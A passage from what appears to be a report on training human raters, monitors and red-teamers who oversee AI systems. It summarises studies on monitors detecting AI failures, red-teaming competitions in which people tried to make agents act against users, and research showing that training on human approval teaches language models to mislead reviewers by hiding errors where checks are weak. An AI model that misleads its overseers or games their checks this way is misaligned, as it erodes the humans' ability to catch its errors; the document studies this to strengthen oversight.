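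An earlier phishing study found that lessons worked no better than emails warning people that failing another test would have consequences. The useful part of both may have been the reminder that phishing happens. This fits the laboratory finding that planted targets help largely by making people think targets are more common. If so, planted errors may keep a monitor alert without teaching her anything new, and she will still need practice sessions for the errors she can't recognise.

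### When the AI gets worse and nobody notices

The errors discussed so far are isolated mistakes in otherwise good work. An AI system can also deteriorate as a whole, and the monitor then needs to notice that errors are no longer rare. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. In the experiment, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI, and the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%.

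The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had become worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. Requiring one group to form its own view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance. In the last block, that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. Attempting a case before getting help is still the right rule for practice, but it may not protect a monitor at work.

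Neely notes that this was a laboratory task on one skill, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that the AI failed more abruptly than most real systems do. In two other recent experiments, participants decided whether to give patients a fictitious treatment. An AI had classified the patients as more or less sensitive to the treatment, but the classifications were wrong, because it worked equally well for both groups in one experiment and for neither in the other. Physicians trusted the classifications and did not use the available information to correct them.

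Seeing the AI fail during training may help monitors stay alert. In a laboratory experiment that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published in 2008, 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make occasional wrong diagnoses in training checked more of the evidence before accepting its later advice. The researchers thought this would reduce the risk of following false advice but might not remove it. Monitors should therefore see the AI fail during training, and in at least one session its performance should drop sharply without warning.

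An organisation should not rely on people to notice such a decline, though. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue more generally in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that watchfulness is an unreliable safeguard. For tasks with known answers, software can detect a decline more reliably, and cheaply. It could give the AI 20 reference cases every morning and raise an alarm if five or more answers are wrong. If the AI is normally right 90% of the time, this causes a false alarm about one day in 23. If its reliability falls to 60%, the check has a 95% chance of detecting this on the first morning.

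### A day of 500 outputs

No known study has tested planted errors on people who monitor AI, so the following schedule is a starting point based on the evidence from visual search and airports. A monitor reads 500 outputs in a day at 50 seconds each, which takes about seven hours. Five contain natural errors, and the trainers have planted errors in ten others. Suppose she catches 60% of both kinds and flags 2% of the sound outputs:

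| | Outputs | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 485 | 10 | 475 |
| Natural errors | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Planted errors | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The software alerts her at once when she has flagged or missed a planted error, and shows her where it was. It does not confirm each sound output she passes, because constant confirmation would raise her threshold for flagging. It removes the six planted errors from her flags, leaving her colleagues 13 outputs to investigate, three of which are faulty.

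She spends about eight minutes a day reading the planted errors and another ten on the feedback, a total of 18 minutes, or 4% of her day. If they raised her catch rate by 7.6 percentage points, as in Becker's eye-tracking experiment, she would catch one more natural error every two or three days, and each extra catch would require about 48 minutes of planted errors and feedback. If they raised it by only two points, each would require about three hours.

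The smaller gain is more likely because planting ten errors raises the share of faulty outputs only from 1% to 3%, which is still low compared with the laboratory studies. In the eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised the share from 20% to 40%. To reach even 20%, the trainers would have to plant 95 errors a day, which would take up nearly three of her seven hours.

A short burst of practice is a quicker way to make errors feel common. The monitor could begin each shift with ten practice cases, five of them faulty, and get feedback on each. This would take about a quarter of an hour and bring her total training time to roughly 8% of the day. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts in this kind of work. If she catches a smaller share of planted errors in the afternoon, the trainers could add a second burst after lunch.

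Planted errors also help measure a supervisor's catch rate, since she otherwise never learns about the two natural errors she passed. One day's ten planted errors are too few to judge her on, because someone who catches 60% on average will catch three or fewer about one day in 18. After a month of 20 working days, the standard error of her catch rate is 3.5 percentage points.

The trainers can also use these records to set the length of a shift. Half-hour blocks with a break or different work between them are a reasonable starting guess. The trainers should scatter planted errors of equal difficulty at random through the day and compare catch rates in the first half with those in the second. With ten monitors and a month of records, the standard error of the difference is about two points, so they could detect a drop of five points. If catch rates fall, the blocks or the day should be shorter.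 If catch rates are low from the start, shorter shifts won't help, and the trainers should look instead at how rare the errors are or how skilled the monitors are.

Preparing the planted cases takes longer than reading them. Ten a day comes to about 2,200 a year, and at 15 minutes to write and check each one, that is 550 hours. Several monitors can share the same cases if they do not discuss them. The trainers should include every error type they care about, because monitors may get no better at catching a type that is never planted.

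The loss of trust is harder to estimate. Two thirds of the errors in this stream are planted, so a monitor who finds one has good reason to think it is a drill. She may then treat a real theft of passwords as another test, so the software must tell her immediately whether the error was planted. Some employees in phishing studies valued the chance to practise, but others reported stress or grew tired of warnings. Trainers should tell monitors beforehand that the stream contains planted errors and explain how the results will be used. The healthcare organisation in Ho's trial assured its staff that their results would not affect their employment, and the same promise would give monitors less reason to flag everything to protect themselves.

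Planted errors can also do damage if they reach customers. When a monitor passes an output with a planted error, the software must hold that output back and send on the original. Someone still needs to review the original properly, since it may contain a natural error.

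## Training red-teamers, who must find failures that nobody has listed

Raters and monitors judge outputs that somebody else supplies, so trainers can prepare cases with known answers. A red-teamer has to produce the failures herself, and nobody knows how many a system contains, so trainers can't calculate what share she found or base her practice on a fixed set of reference answers. Finding a failure is also less useful once somebody has recorded it, whereas a monitor still needs to catch the same kind of error every time it appears.

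Known failures also go out of date. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to make AI agents act against their users. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a report from OpenAI, states that none of the human attacks in the competition's dataset worked on the company's later model GPT-5.6. A red-teamer who had memorised those attacks would have found no failures by repeating them on that model.

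### Measuring what a red-teamer finds

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores software that searches for failures on six measures, which suit people equally well. Four of them describe what the red-teamer achieved:

- failures per hour, counting each distinct, confirmed failure once
- severity, meaning how much harm each failure could do
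- coverage, the share of the listed risk areas in which she found something
- novelty, judged against a log of past findings

The other two are safeguards: how often a failure recurs when somebody repeats the attempt, and how many reported failures an expert rejects.

Suppose two red-teamers, Mira and Tom, each spend eight hours testing a customer-service chatbot. The company lists ten risk areas for the chatbot. Mira finds 20 failures, all in privacy, while Tom finds eight across six areas.

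| | Mira | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per hour, including repeats | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Risk areas with a failure | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Distinct failures | 3 | 7 |
| Distinct failures not yet in the log | 1 (serious) | 5 (all minor) |

A raw count would put Mira far ahead, although Tom reported five failures that were new to the company and she reported only one. Her new failure was serious, so her day was worth more than his if the company considers a serious failure as bad as ten minor ones, but less if it considers one only as bad as three. Trainers should report severity separately instead of hiding the weighting in a single score.

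A formula for estimating how many species remain unseen can also show when a red-teamer's search is yielding few new kinds of failure. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes this Good–Turing method, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of finds to estimate the chance that the next find will be of a new kind. If Mira saw one kind of failure 15 times, a second four times and a third once, her chance is 1/20, or 5%. Tom saw six kinds once each and one twice, so his is 6/8, or 75%. Tom's eight finds give only a rough estimate, and both figures assume that the person keeps searching in the same way. Mira's 5% means that her present approach is nearly exhausted, but the chatbot may still have many other weaknesses.

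Real rates vary with the task. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people succeeded 52 times in 45-minute sessions, or about 3.5 times per person per hour, and reported that the work took a lot of effort. Such rates are poor measures for comparing systems. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) warns that a higher number of harmful outputs may only reflect more testing.

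All these counts depend on someone deciding what is a failure, and people often disagree. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 attacks on models built by the AI company Anthropic. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. A red-teamer's score could therefore depend on who reviews her attacks, so her findings need a written standard for success and, like reference answers, a second reviewer.

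### How much red-teamers differ

About 50 of the 324 crowdworkers in Ganguli's project made about 80% of its 38,961 attacks. Some workers were much more effective than others at drawing out harmful responses. Pay may explain part of the volume, since most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations. Some reused a single template many times with small changes, which raised their earnings but taught the researchers little.

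The competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied was just as lopsided. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, and the share was about the same for successes. If the same people led in both, they succeeded no more often per attempt than everyone else and mainly made more attempts. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. These should count as one discovery, though an important one because it affected nine models.

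Skill varied widely in other contests. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025), roughly a third of the players solved every challenge, while many solved very few. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared contestants' scores with their self-reported expertise. Of those with neither AI nor contest experience, 85% completed at most one challenge, while 64% of those with much AI expertise but little contest experience reached intermediate or high scores. These were security puzzles, so the result may not hold for finding biased or harmful advice.

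An organisation could select red-teamers with a short qualifying test. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US exercise that did this, which was open to any adult resident and enrolled 457 people. But a test of set challenges favours people who solve listed problems quickly. A better test would give everyone an open-ended hour and count the distinct failures each person finds across areas.

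A team of excellent puzzle-solvers can also share blind spots. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most red-teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law or ethics. Companies could fill some of these gaps with courses and others by hiring people with different backgrounds.

### Steering effort towards thinly covered areas

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to control which areas red-teamers probe. For each conversation, software filled in a template with up to five instructions. These specified which safety rule to make the model break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate and, for some rules, which demographic group the output should target. They also told the red-teamer to choose a topic in advance. The values were random, so the combinations spread over the intended area. With these instructions,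 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations in January 2024.

The researchers then used software to sort conversations from four sources into 20 topics. Besides their own, they used Anthropic's exercise and a public event at the DEF CON hacking convention, both with more open-ended instructions, and conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Their counts give these shares:

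| Share of conversations | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias (two topics) | 42% | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| Three largest topics together | 56% | 52% | 43% | 55% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 30% |
| Software and image analysis | 0% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% |

The structured instructions clearly moved effort to the bias topics the researchers had chosen. They did not spread effort more widely overall, since the three largest topics took up at least as large a share of the total as in the open-ended exercises. Weidinger and colleagues claim only that the instructions gave more control without increasing clustering. The exercises also used different people and models, so the comparison is not an experiment.

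The last two rows show that topics making up 43% of users' complaints received almost no attention in any of the three exercises, so any list of risk areas may have gaps. Many of these complaints may have concerned unhelpful answers rather than dangerous ones, and STAR's red-teamers, unlike users, could not upload files. Still, complaints are an easy way to find areas to add. Ganguli's team noticed a similar gap in its own data. Nobody had tried to obtain harmful code, although the team's models had been trained partly on computer code. The instructions could have mentioned this possibility, but the researchers had kept them open-ended to encourage creativity.

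Weidinger's project also shows that the choice of reviewer affects what counts as a failure. Reviewers from the targeted demographic group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, compared with about 39% for other reviewers (although the paper's text gives 30%). Red-teamers from the targeted group were not significantly more successful than other red-teamers at producing failures.

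*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, whose instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. It then adapted five sets of instructions written for people and gave them to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attempts on five models. Changing the risk area named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under test (1.31). Attempts succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named a broad risk area, 16.1% when they named a narrower one and 17.3% when they also named a specific harm.

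Red-teamers succeeded more often with instructions that included examples (21.7%) than with instructions that didn't (14.4%). There were only five original sets of instructions, so some other difference between them could explain this gap. Success rates also don't measure whether the failures found are new. Examples give red-teamers something to imitate, which could help them succeed more often while narrowing their search.

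Adaptive steering would replace STAR's random choices with choices based on the log. Trainers could draw a grid with risk areas in the rows and kinds of use in the columns, and record the number of attempts and distinct failures found in each cell. The number of attempts matters because a cell with no failures may simply not have been tested. If ten independent attempts have found nothing, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of such attempts is still 26%. After 100 unsuccessful attempts, it is about 3%. These limits apply only to the kinds of attempt already made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that finding no risks does not show that risks are low.

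The next assignment should cover a cell of the grid where failures would be serious and few attempts have been made. Each person's log shows which areas she avoids. Mira might spend two hours of her next day on privacy, where she made her serious find, four in areas she has never tried, and two on anything outside the grid. The hours outside the grid matter because reviewers often used the label "Other" when they sorted the attacks in Ganguli's study by topic. Specialists may need more freedom, since Weidinger's team warns that tight instructions can make it harder for them to use their expertise.

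### What automated testing leaves for people

Software has taken over much of the search for known types of failure. GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues built, learned by attacking other AI models while those models learned to resist it. On scenarios from the competition described earlier, it succeeded far more often than the human participants had. With a single attempt per scenario, GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the human participants. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that its coverage of a grid of risk categories and strategies keeps growing as it generates more automated tests. Software can now work through such a grid faster than a person can by hand.

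*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an earlier comparison, found that people did better than an automated search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both had tried. However, the comparison was between up to several hundred people and one run of the software, and GPT-Red is newer than that software.

In all these contests, the organisers had already chosen the scenarios and defined success. Wallace's team notes that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* finds automation useful when an exercise has clear limits, but says that deciding what counts as a failure often remains subjective. At one event, judges worked all weekend to assess the reports by hand. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft has relied on people to assess content that neither its red team nor language models could evaluate, and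 that it considers people important for questions about culture or emotion.

People and software can also search for failures together. In *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026), people write the initial test cases for image generators and software expands them. One original idea can then produce thousands of tests, so a person who keeps writing variations on it adds almost nothing. Training should therefore reward red-teamers for exploring new areas and finding new kinds of failure, and leave the variations to software.

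### Practice without a list of answers

Trainers can get some reference answers by using an old model whose failures they have already documented. If the log lists 40 failures in ten areas, they can count how many a trainee rediscovers in each area and give her worked examples and practice where she found the fewest. They could use knowledge tracing to follow her progress, because each documented failure works like a test item. But she would be practising on an old model's failures, so trainers should also give her a current model and count only the new failures she finds.

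Training should also vary the models that red-teamers attack. When Wallace's team trained its attacker against a single model, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training it against many different models made its strategies more varied. People may not learn in the same way, but rotating the models takes little effort.

AI suggestions may help red-teamers who are stuck. In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tested a model by hand for ten minutes, then for another ten with a menu of risk categories and attack styles. They then spent half an hour using software that rewrote test prompts from the viewpoint of a person they described. Several said the software's suggestions helped them break out of repetitive patterns, even when they did not use the suggestions. Those who made more edits to the software's prompts had more successes (r =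 0.79), while those who described more people had fewer (r = −0.68). Everyone did the sessions in the same order, so practice could explain any improvement between them. Deng and colleagues call for a controlled experiment.

No known controlled trial has tested adaptive training for red-teamers. Workshops do exist. In one, described in Tech Policy Press' *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond*, participants practised thinking through what could go wrong and then tested a chatbot. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, still list scenario libraries and role prompts for red-teamers as opportunities to develop. The nearest thing to such a trial is *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, an unfinished draft that describes two preregistered online experiments. They test whether rewarding novelty makes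 the search more efficient, rather than whether training does.

A proper trial could adapt the minimum design described earlier. One group would work on areas chosen from their own records and the other on areas chosen at random, as in STAR. Both groups would need the same model and starting log, and neither should see the other's finds, because whoever reported second would lose credit for novelty. Reviewers who don't know which group a finding came from would count new, distinct failures at each level of severity. If people find five failures each on average, the trial would need about 57 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% improvement, even if everyone were equally skilled. Differences in skill as large as those among Ganguli's crowdworkers would raise that number a lot, though a baseline session for everyone would lower it somewhat.

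## Testing for overfitting to known failure types

A rater's or monitor's test results may improve every month while she gets no better, or even worse, at catching types of error she wasn't taught. This is overfitting, a term from machine learning for when a model does well only on the data used to train it. Trainers can overlook it because they usually test raters and monitors on the error types they taught. It is easier to notice when a red-teamer keeps finding the same kinds of failure, because the log records every find.

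Training could have this effect in three ways:

- Attention goes to the taught types. A rater who has learned to open every source has less time left for redoing sums.
- People learn a habit of response instead of becoming more accurate. A monitor might start flagging every source she has never heard of, which happens to work on the practice cases.
- The errors change. A new model makes different mistakes, and its developers may have trained it on the verdicts of the people who took the course.

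### The break-even share

Suppose a course raises the catch rate on taught types from 45% to 75% but lowers it on all other types from 45% to 35%. If s is the share of errors that belong to taught types, the overall catch rate after the course is

75% × s + 35% × (1 − s)

| Share of errors that belong to taught types | Catch rate before the course | Catch rate after the course |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 59% |
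| 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 20% | 45% | 43% |

While taught types make up 60% of errors, the course is a clear success. If a new model cuts their share to 20%, the same overseers catch fewer errors than they did before the course. The share at which the course makes no difference is

break-even share = loss / (gain + loss) = 10 / (30 + 10) = 25%

If the catch rate on other types fell by only two points, the course would be worth having as long as taught types made up more than about 6% of errors. The formula counts every error equally, but trainers can use shares of harm instead of shares of errors. If untaught errors do three times as much harm on average as taught ones, taught types that make up 60% of errors account for only a third of the harm.

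The share could plausibly change a lot. On the school mathematics problems described earlier, the share of errors in groups worth teaching was less than a third as large for GPT-4o as for GPT-3.5. However, the ten-point loss is a made-up figure, and no known study has measured such a loss in overseers. The closest evidence is the small experiment in which lessons about a model's weak subjects made people worse at predicting its failures on two subjects the lessons didn't mention.

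### Training people to avoid named errors

Personnel psychologists encountered the problem of learned habits decades ago, when they trained managers to rate employees. Managers often give one person similar scores for every quality, which psychologists call halo, or give nearly everyone good scores, which they call leniency. In rater error training, a trainer defines these errors, shows examples and tells the managers to avoid them.

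The managers did avoid them, and psychologists assumed that their ratings had become more accurate. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) reviews the studies that tested this assumption. Walter Borman found no improvement in accuracy in 1975 or 1979. In 1980, John Bernardin and Earl Pence found that trained raters were less accurate than untrained ones. A 1988 comparison also reported a decline on one measure of accuracy.

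Bernardin and Pence attributed this to raters learning a new pattern of response, with lower scores and bigger differences between qualities. But some of what the training treated as error may have been accurate. An organisation that dismisses its weakest staff will have mostly good workers left, and someone who plans well may also organise well. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of these errors and measures of accuracy. Low halo or leniency is therefore almost no evidence that a manager's ratings are right.

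The comparison with overseers is loose, because halo and leniency are faults in the rater and a bad citation is a fault in the output, but the risk is similar. If a course warned overseers that AI models invent sources, and a supervisor then counted how often the overseers flagged citations, the count would go up whether or not they had learned to tell good citations from bad ones.

### Teaching a shared standard instead

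Frame-of-reference training grew out of these disappointing results. The trainer explains each quality raters will score and describes what good, average and poor performance look like. Trainees then rate recorded examples, and the trainer tells them what scores experts gave and why.

This works better. A 1994 meta-analysis found that it improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and found a gain of 0.50, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). The size of the gain depended on how researchers measured accuracy.

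It is less clear that the shared standard caused the improvement. Stamoulis points out that in three of the early studies, only the frame-of-reference group practised with feedback, and in two it also trained for longer. When Bernardin and Pence tried a 45-minute version without practice or feedback, trainees rated more accurately than people who had taken error training, but no more accurately than people with no training. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, also complain that past studies lacked rigorous control groups. Practice with feedback may account for much of the benefit, which would strengthen the case for adaptive training.

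Warnings about errors may also do no harm when people learn the standard at the same time. Rosales Sánchez and her co-authors tested several courses on 85 students and then on 42 employees. People who took a course combining error training, the standard and observation practice rated an employee's work most like the experts did. The groups were small, with only 15 students in the combined course.

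### How the mix of practice cases shapes expectations

People also learn from a course how common each answer is. Le, Edmonds and colleagues studied this in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (2010), with 255 crowdworkers who judged whether products in an online shop's search results matched the search. Of the results used to test them, 82.67% were "not matching". The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of five sets of practice questions, which differed in how often "not matching" was the right answer. Whenever workers got a practice question wrong, they learned the correct answer and a reason for it.

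| "Not matching" answers in practice | Average accuracy of individual workers | Share of "not matching" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 90.9% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 89.5% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 91.5% |

Individual accuracy was highest when the practice questions resembled the real ones. But a worker who answered "not matching" every time would have scored 82.67%, more than the average in any group, so some of that accuracy may have been habit. When Le and colleagues took the majority verdict on each result, the most even mix did best, with 87.67% right, compared with 85% for the mix that resembled the real results. These differences are small, the researchers report no significance tests, and only 17 to 37 workers passed the training in each group. They suggest that workers notice which answer is common and then overlook the exceptions.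 This would also fit the visual search experiments, where planting some targets did not help students find a target that was never planted.

This is a problem for adaptive training, which deliberately gives people a skewed mix of errors. An overseer who has spent two weeks on bad citations has good reason to expect more of them. Trainers could correct this expectation just before real work begins. *How to Best Serve Micro-tasks to the Crowd when there Is Class Imbalance* (2017) reports that when relevant documents were rare, crowdworkers judged better if they saw the relevant ones first. The short warm-up proposed earlier for monitors should therefore include every error type, especially those the monitor has not practised lately.

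### What baggage screeners learn

*Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, 2004) tested whether practice at finding some threats helps people find others. Sixteen novices searched X-ray images of bags for knives over five sessions. Each session had 300 bags, a fifth of which contained a knife. For the first four sessions, each person saw the same four knives in different bags and positions. In the fifth, the researchers switched to four knives of other shapes.

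| | First session | Fourth session | Fifth session, new knives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 71% | 80% | 76% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Chance of looking at the knife | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Catch rate when they looked at it | 77% | 89% | 85% |

A little over half of the gain carried over to the new knives. The eye-tracking data show that practice made people better at recognising a knife once they had looked at it, but no more likely to look in the right place. Part of that recognition skill seems to have been specific to the knives they knew, which would explain why the rest of the gain did not carry over. The experiment had no control group, so familiarity with the task and the bags could explain some of the gain that carried over.

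Professional screeners did better. At the European airport where 97 screeners used X-Ray Tutor, half of the threats in the test were in the program's library, and each of the others looked similar to one of these. After three months, d′ rose by 1.19 standard deviations for the trained threats and 0.92 for the look-alikes. At a second airport, with 84 screeners, the gains were 1.77 and 1.24. The researchers accept that close resemblance may explain the result. In 2005, Smith and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply when they replaced practised objects with new ones from the same categories.

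None of these experiments held out a whole category from training. A screener who finds a new knife has not shown that she would find an unfamiliar chemical. Similarly, an overseer trained on bad citations should be much more likely to catch a new bad citation than an omitted warning. The narrow gains from guided tutoring in mathematics fit this pattern.

Radiologists who have found one abnormality on a scan become more likely to miss another, a related problem known as satisfaction of search. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* also lists several targets in one image among the difficulties of screening. Training on known error types could make this worse for overseers, because the error they find first will tend to be a familiar one. The missed error does no damage if a monitor's flag blocks the whole output, but it reaches the customer if a colleague corrects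 only the flagged sentence and sends the answer on.

### How training on approval hides errors

So far, the errors have stayed the same while people learned. But AI developers also train their models on people's verdicts, which changes the errors that remain. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that training on human feedback makes outputs look correct to human judges. If reviewers reliably catch one kind of error and miss another, training discourages only the first. The remaining errors will therefore be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them, and may become harder to spot as training continues. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

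Bowkis and his co-authors also expect AI systems to make "alien mistakes", which no human colleague would make. Their example is an AI agent that builds a test of whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to that model that it is being tested. A reviewer can easily correct this mistake but may never think to look for it. A list of error types based on human mistakes would not include it.

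*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of training on approval. The researchers trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on people's judgements. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer about a long text, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. They did not know which outputs came from before the training and which from after. For the question-answering task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on judgements of similar answers and the other on votes from a public chatbot site.

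| Share of wrong outputs that people accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, reward from judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, reward from public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more correct, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. Lower effort does not explain this, because the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, and people used the full three minutes for answers written both before and after it.

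In the programming task, training shifted the model's errors away from the ones people checked for. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check each program. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available. After training, the model wrote wrong programs that passed all of a student's three to five tests. Its programs were also harder to read, so students had to rely on their tests. Many students began by looking for code that would fail in unusual cases, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer mistakes of that kind.

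These models are now very old, the time limits were short, and for the programs the reward only imitated human judgement. But in a useful comparison within the experiment, models rewarded for being correct gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

### Do trained raters escape this or only move the blind spot?

Trained raters give a better training signal, so the next model should make fewer of the errors they have learned to catch. What happens next depends on whether those errors disappear or give way to others. Take 1,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty, and the catch rates from the break-even example:

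| | Taught errors | Other errors | Missed by trained raters | Missed by untrained raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 40 | 41 | 55 |
| New model, most taught errors gone | 10 | 40 | 28.5 | 27.5 |
| New model, taught errors replaced by others | 20 | 80 | 57 | 55 |

If most of the taught errors disappear, the catch rate falls from 59% to 43%, but fewer errors get past the raters than before. The blind spot has moved, but training has still helped. The course is now slightly worse than no course, so trainers should replace it. If other errors replace the taught ones, trained raters miss 57 errors, compared with 41 on the original model. Wen and colleagues' results look more like this case, because correctness hardly changed while wrong outputs became harder to catch. The table may also be too optimistic, because it assumes the remaining errors do not become more convincing.

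If the course teaches raters only to confirm that a source exists, a model can satisfy them by citing real sources that do not support its claims. Once raters also learn to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim, the easiest way to satisfy them is to cite a source that supports the claim. The comparison with models rewarded for correctness supports this reasoning, although the researchers did not train any raters.

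Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues mention selecting and training judges as one way to improve human judgement, but think such measures are probably insufficient because human judgement is fundamentally limited. Their argument concerns the kind of research where adaptive training has little to offer anyway. Adaptive training has better prospects on other work, but it will need to continue as the errors change.

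Raters and monitors should probably not take identical courses. If both groups miss the same kinds of errors, an AI trained on the raters' verdicts will keep making errors that the monitors also miss. Monitors who learn some checks that raters don't would have a better chance of catching what the raters let through. No known study has tested this.

### How to test for overfitting

To detect overfitting, the minimum trial described earlier needs a few changes.

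1. Hold out whole error types. With eight types, half of the trained overseers could learn the first four and the other half the last four. Everyone then takes a test on all eight. Each type is taught to one half and held out from the other, so differences in difficulty cancel out.
2. Add outputs from a model that supplied no practice cases, with the errors it made by itself. Experts should review these outputs without using the list of error types, or they will mostly find errors that are already on it.
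3. Hold the delayed test about four weeks later, since habits and skills may fade at different speeds.
4. Always include the third group, which does unrelated work.

The third group, which only takes the tests, matters because people can improve just by being tested. In the experiments by Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, people became better at reporting what had happened in a short film each time they were tested, whatever training they had received. Without the third group, this kind of improvement could hide a real loss on held-out types.

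Airport researchers already use a weaker version of held-out testing. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes a test in which 124 professional screeners inspected 128 bags, half of which contained a prohibited item: a gun, a knife or an explosive. The training system at their airport contained none of these specific items, but it did not exclude their categories, so the test held out only individual objects.

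Trainers must group failure types by the check that exposes them and hold out whole groups. Invented journals do not count as held out if the practice cases had invented authors, because the same check exposes both. The software must not assign practice on a held-out type, even when it is a trainee's weakest. After the trial, trainers can teach the held-out types to everyone, but they will need new ones for the next trial.

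A lower catch rate on held-out types can mean that overseers have become worse at recognising these errors, or that they have become more reluctant to flag anything that does not resemble a taught error. Suppose the rate falls from 45% to 35%. If overseers still flag 10% of comparable sound outputs, d′ has fallen from 1.16 to 0.90, and their recognition has worsened. If they now flag only 6%, d′ is almost unchanged at 1.17, and only their reluctance has increased. A reminder or a varied warm-up might correct this reluctance.

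The trial has to be fairly large. If each person judges 20 faulty outputs of held-out types and everyone is equally skilled, the trial needs about 19 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 45% to 35%. It needs about 54 per group if people's true catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Even with 54 per group, the 95% range for the loss would be about 3 to 17 points. With a gain of exactly 30 points, the break-even share could then be anywhere from 9% to 36%.

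The share of errors that belong to taught types is also uncertain, and estimates will tend to be too high. Reviewers find familiar errors more easily, so the errors they miss are mostly of other types. The true share can therefore fall below a course's break-even share while the recorded share is still well above it.

### Remedies

Varying the practice cases has the best support, though mainly for recognizing new examples of known failure types. The main evidence is the airport comparison described earlier, in which the program with more varied images worked much better but also differed in other ways. For overseers, variety would mean practicing on bad citations from several models, in long and short answers about medicine, law and history.

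General checking routines might help with failure types that training hasn't covered. In targetless training, novices learn what harmless objects look like and never study the threats. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes four experiments in which people learned 14 categories of permitted items and could then search simulated baggage effectively by recognising what was safe.

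An overseer could work in a similar way. She would go through an answer claim by claim, mark each one she can confirm and investigate the rest, instead of looking for known errors. Frame-of-reference training is partly similar, because it also teaches people what good work looks like. The routine is slow, however. At a minute per claim, an answer with 20 claims would take 20 minutes, so a monitor who has 50 seconds per output could not use it. It suits raters, or auditors who examine a small sample closely. Even they would need a separate step for omissions, since a missing warning leaves no claim to check.

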